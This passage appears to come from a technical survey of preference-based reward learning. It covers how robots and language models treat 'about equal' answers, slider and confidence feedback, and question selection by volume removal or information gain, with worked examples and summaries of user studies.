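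Later robot studies have also used strict queries. Tung and colleagues asked participants to select the trajectory they preferred. In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025), eight people walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance from a powered hip brace, 5 seconds with none and 20 seconds with another pattern, and then had to choose the one they preferred. Each person made 12 comparisons. If two patterns felt the same, an arbitrary choice between them used up one of only 12 answers and almost a minute of walking.

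Holladay and colleagues compared the two kinds of query with real people. Their algorithm, which let people say they were uncertain, needed fewer queries than algorithms that forced a choice, and was nearly as accurate. But the participants compared the lengths of two lines rather than robot behaviors, because the researchers wanted questions with a known right answer. Length is a single quantity, so a person who hesitated was almost certainly seeing a small difference, and nobody finds two lines impossible to compare or dislikes both. The experiment therefore supports the threshold model in a setting where the model is most likely to hold.

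In a user study for his dissertation, Bıyık compared weak queries with answers on a slider, and the robot learned faster from the slider. The study had no group with strict queries, so it doesn't show whether the "about equal" option helped. None of these studies uses real people to compare strict and weak queries on robot motions, so the evidence for weak queries in robotics comes mainly from simulations.

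### What happens when an indifferent person has to choose

Leaving out the third button doesn't make ties disappear. In a strict query, people who would have answered "about equal" pick A or B, and the robot can't tell their answers from real preferences. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the consequences for a robot or language model that fits the Boltzmann formula to such answers. They assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and, when forced, decide their ties by a fair coin toss. Even with unlimited data, the learned gap is then

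g + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−g))]

with θ = exp(δ) as before. The second term always has the opposite sign to g, so the robot underestimates how strongly people feel. The error is never larger than ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.43 for δ = 1.

Discarding the ties has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues describe this as common practice in training language models and mention that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs of similar responses. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the remaining answers are more reliable than the Boltzmann formula predicts, and the robot takes the extra reliability for a larger gap. With δ = 1, the two shortcuts give these results:

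| True gap | Learned after forced coin tosses | Learned after discarding ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 5 | 4.57 | 5.98 |

In this case, forced choice shrinks small gaps by about a fifth and a gap of 5 by less than a tenth. A fitted β can absorb most of this error, but it could absorb all of it only if every gap shrank by the same factor. The error never reverses a preference, because a larger true gap always leads to a larger learned one. The harm is likely to be modest for a robot that needs only the direction of a few weights. The error matters more when the robot needs the size of a gap, for example to decide whether a small improvement is worth another ten seconds.

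The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that people who see two options as about equal toss a coin when forced to choose. In the threshold model, a person who answers "about equal" has still perceived a small difference. If they follow that faint impression when forced to choose, they pick A whenever the perceived gap is above zero, which is exactly the Boltzmann model, and the bias vanishes. Forcing a choice can then be useful, because faint impressions are right more often than not. Real people probably sometimes follow the impression and sometimes choose at random. A designer could test this by asking people who answered "about equal" to choose anyway, and checking how well the robot's learned reward predicts those choices. If it does no better than chance on pairs with a moderate predicted gap, the choices are coin tosses.

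Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias is worth correcting in at least some cases. In a simulation with a known reward, the model with ties estimated gaps more accurately than the plain one, although the average advantage was only 0.02 to 0.04. They then trained on a large set of strict human choices between chatbot responses, subtracting the predicted bias during training. A small language model's accuracy at predicting held-out human choices rose from 53% to 60% at θ = 5, the best of the values they tried. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred responses from the version trained with the correction in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a winner.

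### Ties in language-model training

Chen and colleagues tested the tie models on direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the Boltzmann formula to train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. For each sentence in a Chinese-English test set, their model produced 32 translations, and an automatic quality measure scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

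When the researchers added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO and counted the translation with the slightly higher score as the winner, the translations got worse. When they marked the same pairs as ties and used the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula, quality stayed about as high as without the pairs, and the trained model stayed closer to the original. Pairs of nearly equal quality are thus harmless or mildly useful if the learner can treat them as ties instead of wins.

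They also checked whether the models could recognise ties in new pairs, half of them clear and half tied. Using the Rao-Kupper rule, a model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone classified 60% of the pairs correctly but identified only 33% of the ties. It often predicted an almost certain winner between translations of nearly equal quality. A model trained with ties classified 73% of the pairs correctly and identified 72% of the ties, but accuracy on the clear pairs fell from 87% to 75%.

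The ties in this experiment came from a quality score, so the tied options were close in quality. Liu and colleagues also labelled ties without people, using language models to decide which pairs in the chatbot data were tied. As they raised the share of tied pairs in the training data, training with a tie model beat ordinary DPO by a growing margin. Both results support modelling ties that reflect small gaps, but these experiments also didn't test ties that people report for other reasons.

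### When people call too many ties

The main argument against the "about equal" button is that people may use it to avoid thinking. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers taught a simulated arm to open a window. The researchers asked them to avoid ties so that each of the 400 queries would produce a decision. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward above the animation as a rough guide, which makes close calls easier to settle. The instruction reflects a worry about overuse, but the experiment did not measure the effect of overuse because it had no comparison group that could call ties.

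In the cup example with δ = 1, about 29% of the answers to the question about A and B are ties, and the weak query yields 0.36 bits. With δ = 3, the share of ties rises to 79% and the query yields 0.16 bits, about half as much as a strict query. A third button therefore helps only while people use it for a minority of close calls. If most answers are ties, the designer should first check whether the questions are too hard, since the robot may be showing pairs that are almost the same.

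Overusing "about equal" does more damage if the robot assumes a small δ. Suppose a bored participant gives that answer to every question. The robot treats each tie as evidence that the two options have nearly equal rewards, but if the questions vary every feature, no weight vector of length 1 can make all the gaps small. The robot will choose the weights that best fit the ties, even though the ties don't reflect the participant's preferences. If it learns δ too, it can explain the ties with a large δ instead, and each tie then has less influence on the weights.

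There is little evidence that this happens with people. Liu and colleagues suspect overuse in one experiment, where training with ties worked somewhat less well, but the labeller was the language model Qwen. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Qwen marked 3,553 as tied, while Llama marked 847.

The designer can look for overuse by plotting the share of ties against the predicted gap. With careful answers, the share falls as the gap grows. A flat line suggests that the person presses the button regardless of the options. If the share stays high only on pairs with strong trade-offs, people probably can't compare them, and a separate "can't compare" button would help. Assuming a minimum error rate also limits how much careless ties can mislead the robot. If 10% of answers are assumed to be random, spread evenly over the three buttons, a tie is only 9.5 times as likely at a gap of zero as at a gap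 of 5, instead of 30 times without this assumption.

### Setting or learning the threshold

A quick way to set δ is to decide how often people should call a tie when two options are exactly equal. If that share is t, the threshold model gives

δ = ln((1 + t) / (1 − t))

Chen and colleagues assume that people answer "about equal" half the time when two options have equal reward, which means θ = 3 and δ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1, which means people give that answer 46% of the time.

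Measuring t is better than assuming it. The designer needs pairs whose gap is zero whatever the person wants, such as two arm motions that look different but have the same features. If a person calls a tie on 10 of 20 such pairs, the estimate of δ is 1.10, with a plausible range of roughly 0.6 to 1.8. These pairs also test the feature list, because if people agree that one of the two motions is better, the list is missing something they care about. Showing the same video twice would be simpler, but people might notice that the videos are identical and call more ties.

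Calibration with a known reward gives β and δ together. Suppose all the questions have the same gap, a share p of the answers is right and a share q is wrong. Write logit(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)). Then

β × gap = (logit(p) − logit(q)) / 2

δ = −(logit(p) + logit(q)) / 2

If a person answers 40 questions with a gap of 1, getting 26 right and 4 wrong and calling 10 "about equal", the estimates are β ≈ 1.4 and δ ≈ 0.8. With only 4 wrong answers, both estimates are rough and need a prior, as β did when it was estimated alone.

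The robot can also learn δ along with the weights, just as it can learn β. Choosing questions is harder, because a question may reveal more about the person's threshold than about what they want. Bıyık and colleagues give two solutions. The exact one scores each question by what it would reveal about the weights, averaged over the possible values of δ, but it needs a fresh set of weight samples for every value. The other needs less computation. It scores questions by what they would reveal about the weights and δ together, so part of the questioning goes toward learning the threshold. They used this second method in the test with unknown δ. Holladay and colleagues deliberately avoid learning the threshold. CLAUS pairs each candidate for what the person wants with several values of ε, and a question's score does not count how well it tells those values apart.

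Learning δ also helps when a person never answers "about equal". If the robot assumes δ = 1, it takes the answer "A" to mean that the perceived gap exceeded 1. That answer is 4.2 times as likely if the true gap is 1 as if it is −1, compared with 2.7 times in a strict query. If the person always picks A or B, out of habit or because they think "about equal" would be unhelpful, the robot will be too confident in every answer. A robot that learns δ will have moved its estimate towards zero after a dozen questions without an "about equal" answer, and at zero the threshold model becomes the Boltzmann model.

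## Sliders, strength labels and stated confidence

An "about equal" answer indicates a small reward gap, but an "A" or "B" answer can mean anything from a faint preference to a strong one. With a slider, the person can also show how much better one trajectory is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) model how people answer with a slider and compare slider answers with "A", "B" or "about equal" answers, in simulation and with real people.

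### From a reward gap to a slider position

The slider runs from −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, to 1, a strong preference for the other. If positive positions favour B over A, the model starts from

ψ = (R(B) − R(A)) / (αD)

and cuts ψ off at −1 and 1. D is the largest gap between any two trajectories the robot can show, by the person's own weights. The saturation fraction α, above 0 and at most 1, describes how the person uses the slider. At α = 1 they push it to the end only for the largest gap there is, while at α = 0.25 a quarter of that gap is enough. The model then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and rounds the result to the slider's step.

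A slider step of 0.1 gives 21 positions. A step of 0.5 gives five, which a designer could label "much better" and "slightly better" on each side and "about equal" in the middle. Strength labels are therefore a coarse slider. A step of 1 leaves only −1, 0 and 1, the three answers of a weak query. The person then answers "about equal" when the noisy position lies within 0.5 of the middle, which is a threshold model with normal errors and a threshold of αD/2.

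Suppose the three cup trajectories are all the arm can do. With α = 1 and no noise, the three people would answer like this:

| Person | Largest gap D | B against A | C against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.40 | 0.79 towards A | 1 towards C |
| Balanced | 0.24 | 0.75 towards B | 0.25 towards C |
| Careful | 0.44 | 1 towards B | 0.34 towards B |

A choice gives the robot only an inequality. If someone picks B over A and C over B, their weight on distance must lie between 0.83 and 1.67 times their weight on speed. A slider position short of the ends gives an equation. The balanced person's positions, 0.75 and 0.25, mean that the gap between B and A is three times the gap between C and B. With s for the weight on speed and d for the weight on distance,

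0.6d − 0.5s = 3 × (0.5s − 0.3d)

so d = 1.33s, exactly the balanced person's ratio. The robot doesn't need to know α for this, because α and D scale both positions equally. A slider at the end gives an inequality again, though a stricter one than a choice does, since the gap must be at least αD.

Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, the worst possible error after slider answers is never larger than after choices on the same questions. With noise, the advantage can shrink a lot. Suppose the robot thinks the three people equally likely, knows that α = 1 and asks about A and B. It then either hears "B" in a three-answer query or sees the slider 0.7 of the way towards B:

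| Noise | Answer | Hasty | Balanced | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | "B" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| σ = 0.1 | Slider at 0.7 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| σ = 0.35 | "B" | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| σ = 0.35 | Slider at 0.7 | 0% | 59% | 41% |

At σ = 0.1, the slider answer is enough to resolve what the choice alone leaves uncertain. At σ = 0.35, the value the researchers chose for real people, it only makes the balanced person somewhat more likely.

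### Simulated drivers and real participants

The simulation used a driving task with ten features, 71 random weight vectors and four values of α, for 284 simulated people in total. All of them followed the robot's own model with σ = 0.1. After 20 questions chosen by information gain, alignment was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with three-answer questions. The paper's appendix instead gives 0.90 and 0.79, and by its figures ten slider answers did slightly better than 20 three-answer ones. The slider also helped when the robot chose its questions at random. The difference in behaviour was smaller, because the robot that learned from three-answer questions already collected 97% of the possible reward. The slider's lead persisted at σ = 0.3, but it shrank in an easier version of the task with four features.

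In the two user studies, which had 18 and 14 participants, people watched videos of a Fetch robot serving a drink. They answered ten questions for each method, using either three buttons or a slider that moved in steps of 0.1. The robot then predicted their answers to ten random slider questions. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to all ten answers together, so higher is better. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the robot's final trajectory fitted their preferences and how easy each kind of question was.

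| Participants | Questions | Answers | Prediction score | Fit of trajectory | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Random | Three buttons | −51.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 18 | Random | Slider | −36.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 18 | Information gain | Slider | −29.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 14 | Information gain | Three buttons | −46.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 14 | Information gain | Slider | −28.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The robot predicted answers much better with the slider in both studies (p < 0.001). If the scores are natural logarithms, it gave each held-out answer on average 4.5 times as much probability after random slider questions as after random three-answer questions in the first study, and 5.6 times as much in the second.

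By comparison, a program that gave each of the 21 slider positions the same probability would score −30.4. The robot trained with the slider and information gain barely beat that, and the robots trained with three buttons did far worse. Learning too little would not by itself explain their low scores, which suggest that they gave high probabilities to wrong answers. One possible cause is that the three-answer model interprets "A" as a gap of at least about half of αD. If people pick A for much smaller gaps, the robot overestimates how strongly they feel. The researchers also chose the value of σ that best predicted slider answers in a pilot with three people, which may have favoured the slider.

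The form of the test doesn't explain the whole difference. When Wilde and colleagues trained on seven answers and tested on three slider answers and three three-button answers, the slider still did better (p < 0.05). But participants did not rate the resulting trajectories significantly differently. The researchers suspect that ten questions of either kind were enough to find a good trajectory among the 120 available. A robot that only has to serve one drink may therefore gain little from a slider, while one that must compare mediocre options or predict what a person will do has more to gain.

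Participants found the slider slightly but consistently less easy to use (p < 0.01), and they did not find it more expressive. Watching two robot motions usually takes longer than moving a slider, so the extra effort per question is probably worthwhile if the slider positions are informative.

### Confidence as a noise weight

Another approach keeps the choice between A and B and adds a question about how sure the person is. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, used it to personalise the vibrations of a game controller. After each choice, people rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the system set the noise of that comparison accordingly. Leaving out a small constant noise term, the ratings have these effects in its probit model:

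| Stated confidence | Noise | Predicted right answers at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very unsure | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5, very sure | 0.01 | practically 100% |

The noise at the two ends differs by a factor of 900. If someone presses the wrong button and reports being "very sure", that one answer could outweigh many hesitant ones, and the small constant term may not prevent this. Adding a floor on the error rate would be sensible. The system must choose each question before the person states their confidence, so it assumes a fixed noise level for that step.

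Thirteen people each made 40 comparisons, in just under 13 minutes on average. The system then predicted 92.3% of their choices in four test comparisons each. Most of the test comparisons were designed to be easy, such as the best predicted vibration against the worst, and one was a repeat with the sides swapped. Participants reported a low workload, 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 20. But Zhang and colleagues had no group that made the same comparisons without confidence ratings, so the study can't show that the ratings improved anything.

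A noise weight also uses only part of the information in a hesitant answer. Suppose the person picks B over A but is very unsure. With a noise of 9 on the cup example's reward scale, the belief barely changes, going from one third each to 32% hasty, 34% balanced and 34% careful. If the person had instead moved a slider 0.1 towards B, the slider model with σ = 0.35 would give 16%, 70% and 14%, because it treats the small movement as evidence that the reward gap is small. The robot learns more from the slider model when the person hesitates because the choice is close, but the noise weight is safer when the hesitation comes from confusion or inattention.

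*Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (Wu, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) treats confidence as evidence about the gap. The model divides the possible gap sizes into intervals, one for each confidence rating, and learns the boundaries from the data. A rating is most probable when the gap falls in its interval, and less probable the farther the gap is from that interval. The model multiplies the probability of the rating by the probability of the choice, which assumes that the two are independent given the true gap. But a person who misperceives a motion may get both wrong, and the model then counts one mistake twice. The slider model instead has a single error that affects both which side the person chooses and how far they move the slider.

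Wu and colleagues compared learning with and without confidence ratings. They used data from five people who had touched 50 pairs of printed surfaces, judged which was rougher and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. When they trained on 20 answers and tested on 30, the ratings improved predictions for four of the five people. Ratings also helped in a test with videos of walking robots, but all 472 answers in that test came from one of the paper's authors.

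### People use scales differently

The fifth person in the surface data chose the top rating 48% of the time, a rating of 7 or more 84% of the time, and never one below 3. The model's boundaries between ratings that this person hardly used were hard to estimate. Someone like this may be confident or may just like high numbers, and the ratings alone can't show which.

The saturation fraction α accounts for one such difference. With α = 0.25, the balanced person pushes the slider to the end for every pair of cup trajectories, and the robot learns little more than it would from a choice. If the robot assumes α = 1 for this person, it wrongly infers a very large gap from every answer, so Wilde and colleagues estimate α together with the weights. But their model can't describe a cautious person who never moves the slider past the halfway mark, since even α = 1 puts the largest gap at the end.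 Allowing α to exceed 1 would fix this. The model also has no term for a habit of leaning towards one side.

Calibration can establish what a person means by a confidence label. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) tell the person the rewards of two options and ask which of four labels, from "very confident" to "very uncertain", they would use. The average reward gap for each label then sets the noise level for later answers with that label. People may use labels differently when they see numbers than when they watch a robot, a concern that also applies to calibrating β. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed table of noise levels instead of calibrating, and they acknowledge that confidence may vary between people and over time.

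Self-reports about robot behaviour are not arbitrary, though. *DAPPER* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants compared behaviours against a given target and could say that they saw no difference. They said this for about 60% of the most similar pairs and for none of the most different ones. When they stated a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity. These results support a coarse scale more than a fine one, because the experiment didn't ask participants to grade the strength of their preferences.

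A designer can check a person's slider answers by repeating some questions. If the errors are independent and neither answer reaches an end, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so a typical difference of 0.5 corresponds to σ = 0.35. It also helps to fit the robot's model twice, once with the full slider positions and once with only the side of each answer, and compare the two versions on held-out choices. If the full positions don't improve the predictions, the robot should use only the sides for that person. Wu and colleagues suggest asking for confidence only early in a session, when the robot knows least, to limit the extra effort.

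### Asking which pair is easier to compare

A person can also reveal the strength of a preference without using a scale. *Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses distinguishability queries, in which people see two pairs of trajectories, say which pair is easier to tell apart, and then say which trajectory they prefer in that pair only. If the easier pair is the one with the larger gap in how much the person likes its two trajectories, the answer ranks the two gaps by size, and a tendency to pick high numbers on a scale doesn't affect it.

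In the cup-carrying example, the robot arm could offer two pairs together, A against B and A against C. The gaps are 0.31 and 0.08 for the hasty person, 0.18 and 0.24 for the balanced one, and 0.44 and 0.29 for the careful one. If they make no errors, the hasty person chooses the first pair and prefers A, the careful person chooses the first pair and prefers B, and the balanced person chooses the second pair and prefers C, so one query distinguishes all three.

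But how easy a comparison is may depend on more than the gap. Under Shubatt and Yang's account of trade-offs, all three people might find A and C easier to compare, because these options differ in only one feature. The robot would then infer that each of them is the balanced person. Choosing pairs with similar trade-offs would reduce this risk.

Feng and colleagues report faster learning and easier questions on benchmark tasks, particularly in classical control problems, where the strength of preferences matters most. For a robot, the time the person spends watching motions also counts. A query with two separate pairs requires four motions and has four possible answers, so it can provide at most two bits of information. Two strict queries about the same motions have the same limit, so any advantage must come from learning about the size of the gaps and from sparing the person the harder comparison.

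## Choosing questions the person can answer

Before each question, the robot uses its response model to score many trajectory pairs. In their 2019 experiments, Bıyık and colleagues had the robot search a fixed set of 500,000 randomly generated pairs. The robot looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general.

### Volume removal

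Volume removal was an early and popular score for choosing questions. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, credits it to Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 paper. Volume removal treats the robot's belief as a volume spread over all possible weights w. An answer multiplies the belief at each w by the probability of that answer under w. This shrinks the total volume, which the robot then rescales. The robot asks the question that it expects to shrink the volume most before rescaling.

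Write P̄(q) for the probability of answer q, averaged over the robot's belief. Answer q comes up with probability P̄(q) and leaves a share P̄(q) of the volume, so the expected share removed is

volume removed = Σ P̄(q) × (1 − P̄(q)) = 1 − Σ P̄(q)²

The score is highest when the robot considers all answers equally likely. This seems sensible, since an answer the robot can predict teaches it little. But the robot can also be unable to predict an answer because the question is meaningless. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing K copies of the same trajectory gives the highest possible score:

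1. The K values of P̄(q) add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is at least 1/K.
2. The volume removed is therefore at most 1 − 1/K.
3. With K identical trajectories, everyone picks each one with probability 1/K, so every P̄(q) is 1/K and the score reaches this limit.

(The proof in their paper squares the probabilities before averaging them over the belief. That gives a different quantity, but the conclusion is the same.)

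The robot learns nothing from asking a person to compare two identical options. Volume removal still worked in practice because its search for the best pair is imperfect and often stops at a pair that is only better than its neighbours. An "about equal" button also helps, because the answers to an identical pair then no longer split evenly.

### Information gain

Information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about w, is slow to calculate directly, because the robot would have to work out a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used an equivalent form that needs only the current belief:

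information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The first term in the information gain is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over all the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict, although a person with any particular weights would be fairly sure of it.

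Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the person equally likely. Under both, the person picks each option 50% of the time in query 1. In query 2, they pick A 95% of the time under the first hypothesis and 5% of the time under the second.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "A" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robot's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
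| Person's uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal rates the two queries equally because it uses only the average probabilities. Information gain subtracts the person's uncertainty, so the first query gives no information and the second gives 0.71 bits. Subtracting this uncertainty favours easy questions because the Boltzmann model predicts confident answers when the reward gap is large, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate bonus for ease.

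In the cup example, with β = 5 and the hasty, balanced and careful person equally likely, the scores are:

| Pair shown | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.482 | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.305 |
| B and C | 0.483 | 0.975 | 0.808 | 0.167 |
| A and C | 0.397 | 0.846 | 0.818 | 0.028 |
| B and B | 0.500 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises volume removal would show the same trajectory twice. If the designer ruled that out, it would rate the first two pairs almost equally. Comparing A and B gives nearly twice as much information gain as comparing B and C, because the gap between B and C is small for two of the three people.

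Information gain is still in use, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to rewards represented by a neural network. But it doesn't always need the fewest questions. In a simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), the learner needed about 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, compared with 563 chosen by information gain and 413 chosen by a score that focuses on unresolved boundaries between preferred and rejected outcomes. The paper's explanation is that when a reward depends on many quantities, information gain can favor regions with little data, where the candidate rewards disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

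### What people thought of the questions

In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

The researchers then compared the two methods with real people, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for the Fetch robot. In each experiment, participants answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the two options apart. At the end, they compared the trajectories planned from the two methods' learned weights, except with the Fetch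 robot, where the planning would have taken too much computation.

| Result for information gain | Driving | Tossing | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Fewer indistinguishable pairs | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | not significant |
| Preferred final trajectory | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | not tested |

This is good evidence that information gain works better than volume removal with real people. But volume removal is easy to beat because it favors pairs that look alike, and the study had no group that answered random questions. The study also doesn't show how well the response model predicts which of two distinguishable pairs is easier.

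In their later journal paper, Bıyık and colleagues mention follow-up research suggesting that easy questions may also lead people to underestimate what the robot has learned.

### When to stop asking

Each question costs the person time and attention. If c(Q) is the cost of question Q in bits, the robot looks for the question with the largest value of

information gain − c(Q)

and stops when even the best question has a negative value. The cost can be the time the person needs to answer. It could also include the wait for the next question. In an experiment with volume removal that Bıyık and colleagues describe in the journal paper, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained. Generating several questions at once shortens the wait, but *APReL* warns that the top-scoring questions are usually almost identical, so the robot must also make the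 batch diverse.

Suppose the designer subtracts 0.01 bits from a question's value for each second it takes. A question about the cup takes 20 seconds, so the robot asks it only if it is worth more than 0.2 bits. The robot first asks about A and B, which is worth 0.305 bits. If the person answers "B", the robot's belief moves to 10% hasty, 40% balanced and 50% careful. The best next question is A and B again, because the response model treats a repeated answer as new evidence, but it is now worth only 0.16 bits, so the robot stops. If the designer rules out repeats, the best remaining question is B and C, at 0.10 bits.

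Bıyık and colleagues present this rule as optimal. Their proof assumes that earlier answers never make a question more informative. This is true on average for a fixed question, but the robot chooses later questions in response to earlier answers. Suppose every question has a cost of 0.9 bits. The best first question gives 0.89 bits and reveals which feature the person cares about, and a follow-up about that feature then gives 0.98. Under the rule, the robot asks neither question, although together they would give 1.87 bits at a cost of 1.8. The journal paper withdraws a related 2019 claim that choosing one question at a time is guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best sequence, but it keeps the stopping rule. The rule is best treated as a good approximation. In simulations with 100 people per task, the robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

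Another approach measures a question's value by how much the answer would improve the robot's behaviour. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot asks about its next action only if the expected improvement exceeds a threshold. The two measures can rank questions differently. In the cup example, the robot's best plan before any question is C, with an expected reward of 0.892. Asking about A and B would raise this by 0.007 on average, and asking about B and C by 0.009. The second question is better by this measure because A isn't the best trajectory for any of the three people, so the robot only has to decide between B and C.

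Myers and colleagues tested their rule with 22 people in a driving simulation. They compared it with a method that asked whenever it was uncertain how good its best action was, and with one that asked at random times. Their method asked 8.2 questions on average, and the uncertainty method asked 10.3. Their method never asked the same question twice in a row, whereas most of the uncertainty method's questions were repeats. Participants also agreed more strongly that the car had asked at important moments (5.3 out of 7, against 4.0 and 4.2 for the other two methods). For a robot with one fixed task, their rule measures a question's value more directly than bits do. Information about the weights is more useful if the task may change.

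### Telling people what a question is about

One participant in the experiment with the 45-second waits found it hard to work out what the questions were asking and wanted the robot to say so. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues tested this idea. Their response model gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ (Φₗ(A) − Φₗ(B))))

The sum runs over the features, and βₗ sets how much feature l influences this particular answer. The robot doesn't estimate these coefficients. They all have the same value by default, which gives the ordinary Boltzmann model. If the person explains the answer, the robot sets the coefficients of the features they don't name to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

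The idea comes from their earlier work on demonstrations, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which used βₗ to describe how consistently a demonstrator attends to each feature. If someone keeps a cup upright but ignores the laptop, the cup's tilt hardly varies between demonstrations, while its distance to the laptop varies a lot. The robot can't tell from this whether the person overlooked the laptop or doesn't care about it, so it has to ask. It asked for more demonstrations in the earlier work and asks for comparisons in the October study.

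The October method also changes the prior. The robot keeps what the demonstrations showed about the features the person attended to, starts afresh on the neglected ones, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so information gain picks pairs that differ in them. In simulations without explanations, this raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a robot that used the demonstrations as they were. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one version of a task with a stove.

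In the user study, each of the 12 participants went through all four combinations of the new prior and the explanations, each on or off, with ten questions on each of two coffee-carrying tasks. The demonstrations had neglected the distance to the laptop in one task and the distance to the person in the other. When explanations were on, the instructions named the neglected distance.

| Measure | Effect of explanations |
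|---|---|
| Reward after ten questions | higher, p < 0.001 |
| Ease of answering | higher, p = 0.002 |
| Understanding of what the questions were for | higher, p = 0.026 |
| Workload | lower, p = 0.002 |
| Feeling that the questions covered what mattered | not significant, p = 0.113 |

The new prior also raised the reward (p < 0.001), and the two changes together raised it by more than the sum of their separate gains (p = 0.002). Workload fell from about 25 without explanations to about 17 with them, on a scale from 0 to 100. But participants' rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.231).

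These are large effects for a study of 12 people, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, and the demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. In real use, the robot might identify the wrong feature and use its questions on something it had already learned.

Explaining a question also limits what the robot can learn from the answer. Suppose the robot shows A and B and asks the person to judge only the distance to the laptop. All three people in the cup example like distance, so all three will probably say "B". At β = 5, that answer moves the robot's belief from one third each to 27% hasty, 36% balanced and 37% careful, a much smaller shift than without the explanation. The robot learns mainly that the person likes distance, and little about how much speed they would give up for it.

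If the person keeps choosing the more distant trajectory, the robot infers a larger and larger weight on distance. Because the weight vector's length is at most 1, the other weights then have to shrink. Merker and colleagues saw this in simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, the reward peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. They suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot becomes surer of the neglected features, but have not tested this. Until someone does, it seems sensible to explain only the first few questions and then ask about the whole motion.

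### Questions that only look easy

A robot that uses information gain to choose questions picks ones that its response model predicts will be easy for the person to answer. If the model is wrong about what people find difficult, the robot will choose questions that people actually find hard.

In the cup example, the model's difficulty ratings are based only on the reward gaps, so A and B is the easiest pair and A and C is the hardest apart from the identical pair. If Shubatt and Yang's findings on trade-offs carry over to robot motions, this order is backwards, because only the choice between A and B forces people to trade speed against distance. The robot would still learn little from A and C, since everyone gives the same answer, but it would overestimate how much it can learn from A and B.

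Overestimating β causes a different problem. As β grows, the person's predicted uncertainty falls towards zero for every pair with any gap at all, and only the robot's uncertainty is left in the score. Information gain then ranks two-option questions in the same order as volume removal. In the cup example, A and B and B and C both approach 0.92 bits, although the balanced person's gap between B and C is only 0.06. The constant-error model has the same flaw at any error rate. (A wrong β can also make the robot ask for the wrong type of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues found.)

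Tung and colleagues' experiments show how a simulation can fail to reveal this kind of difficulty. Their method, CRED, samples several sets of weights from the belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and shows the pair with the highest information gain. It also rearranges the surroundings, such as the objects on the table, to bring out the differences. They compared it with a method that used the same score to rate random motions in random surroundings. In a simulated navigation task, this second method did at least as well as CRED.

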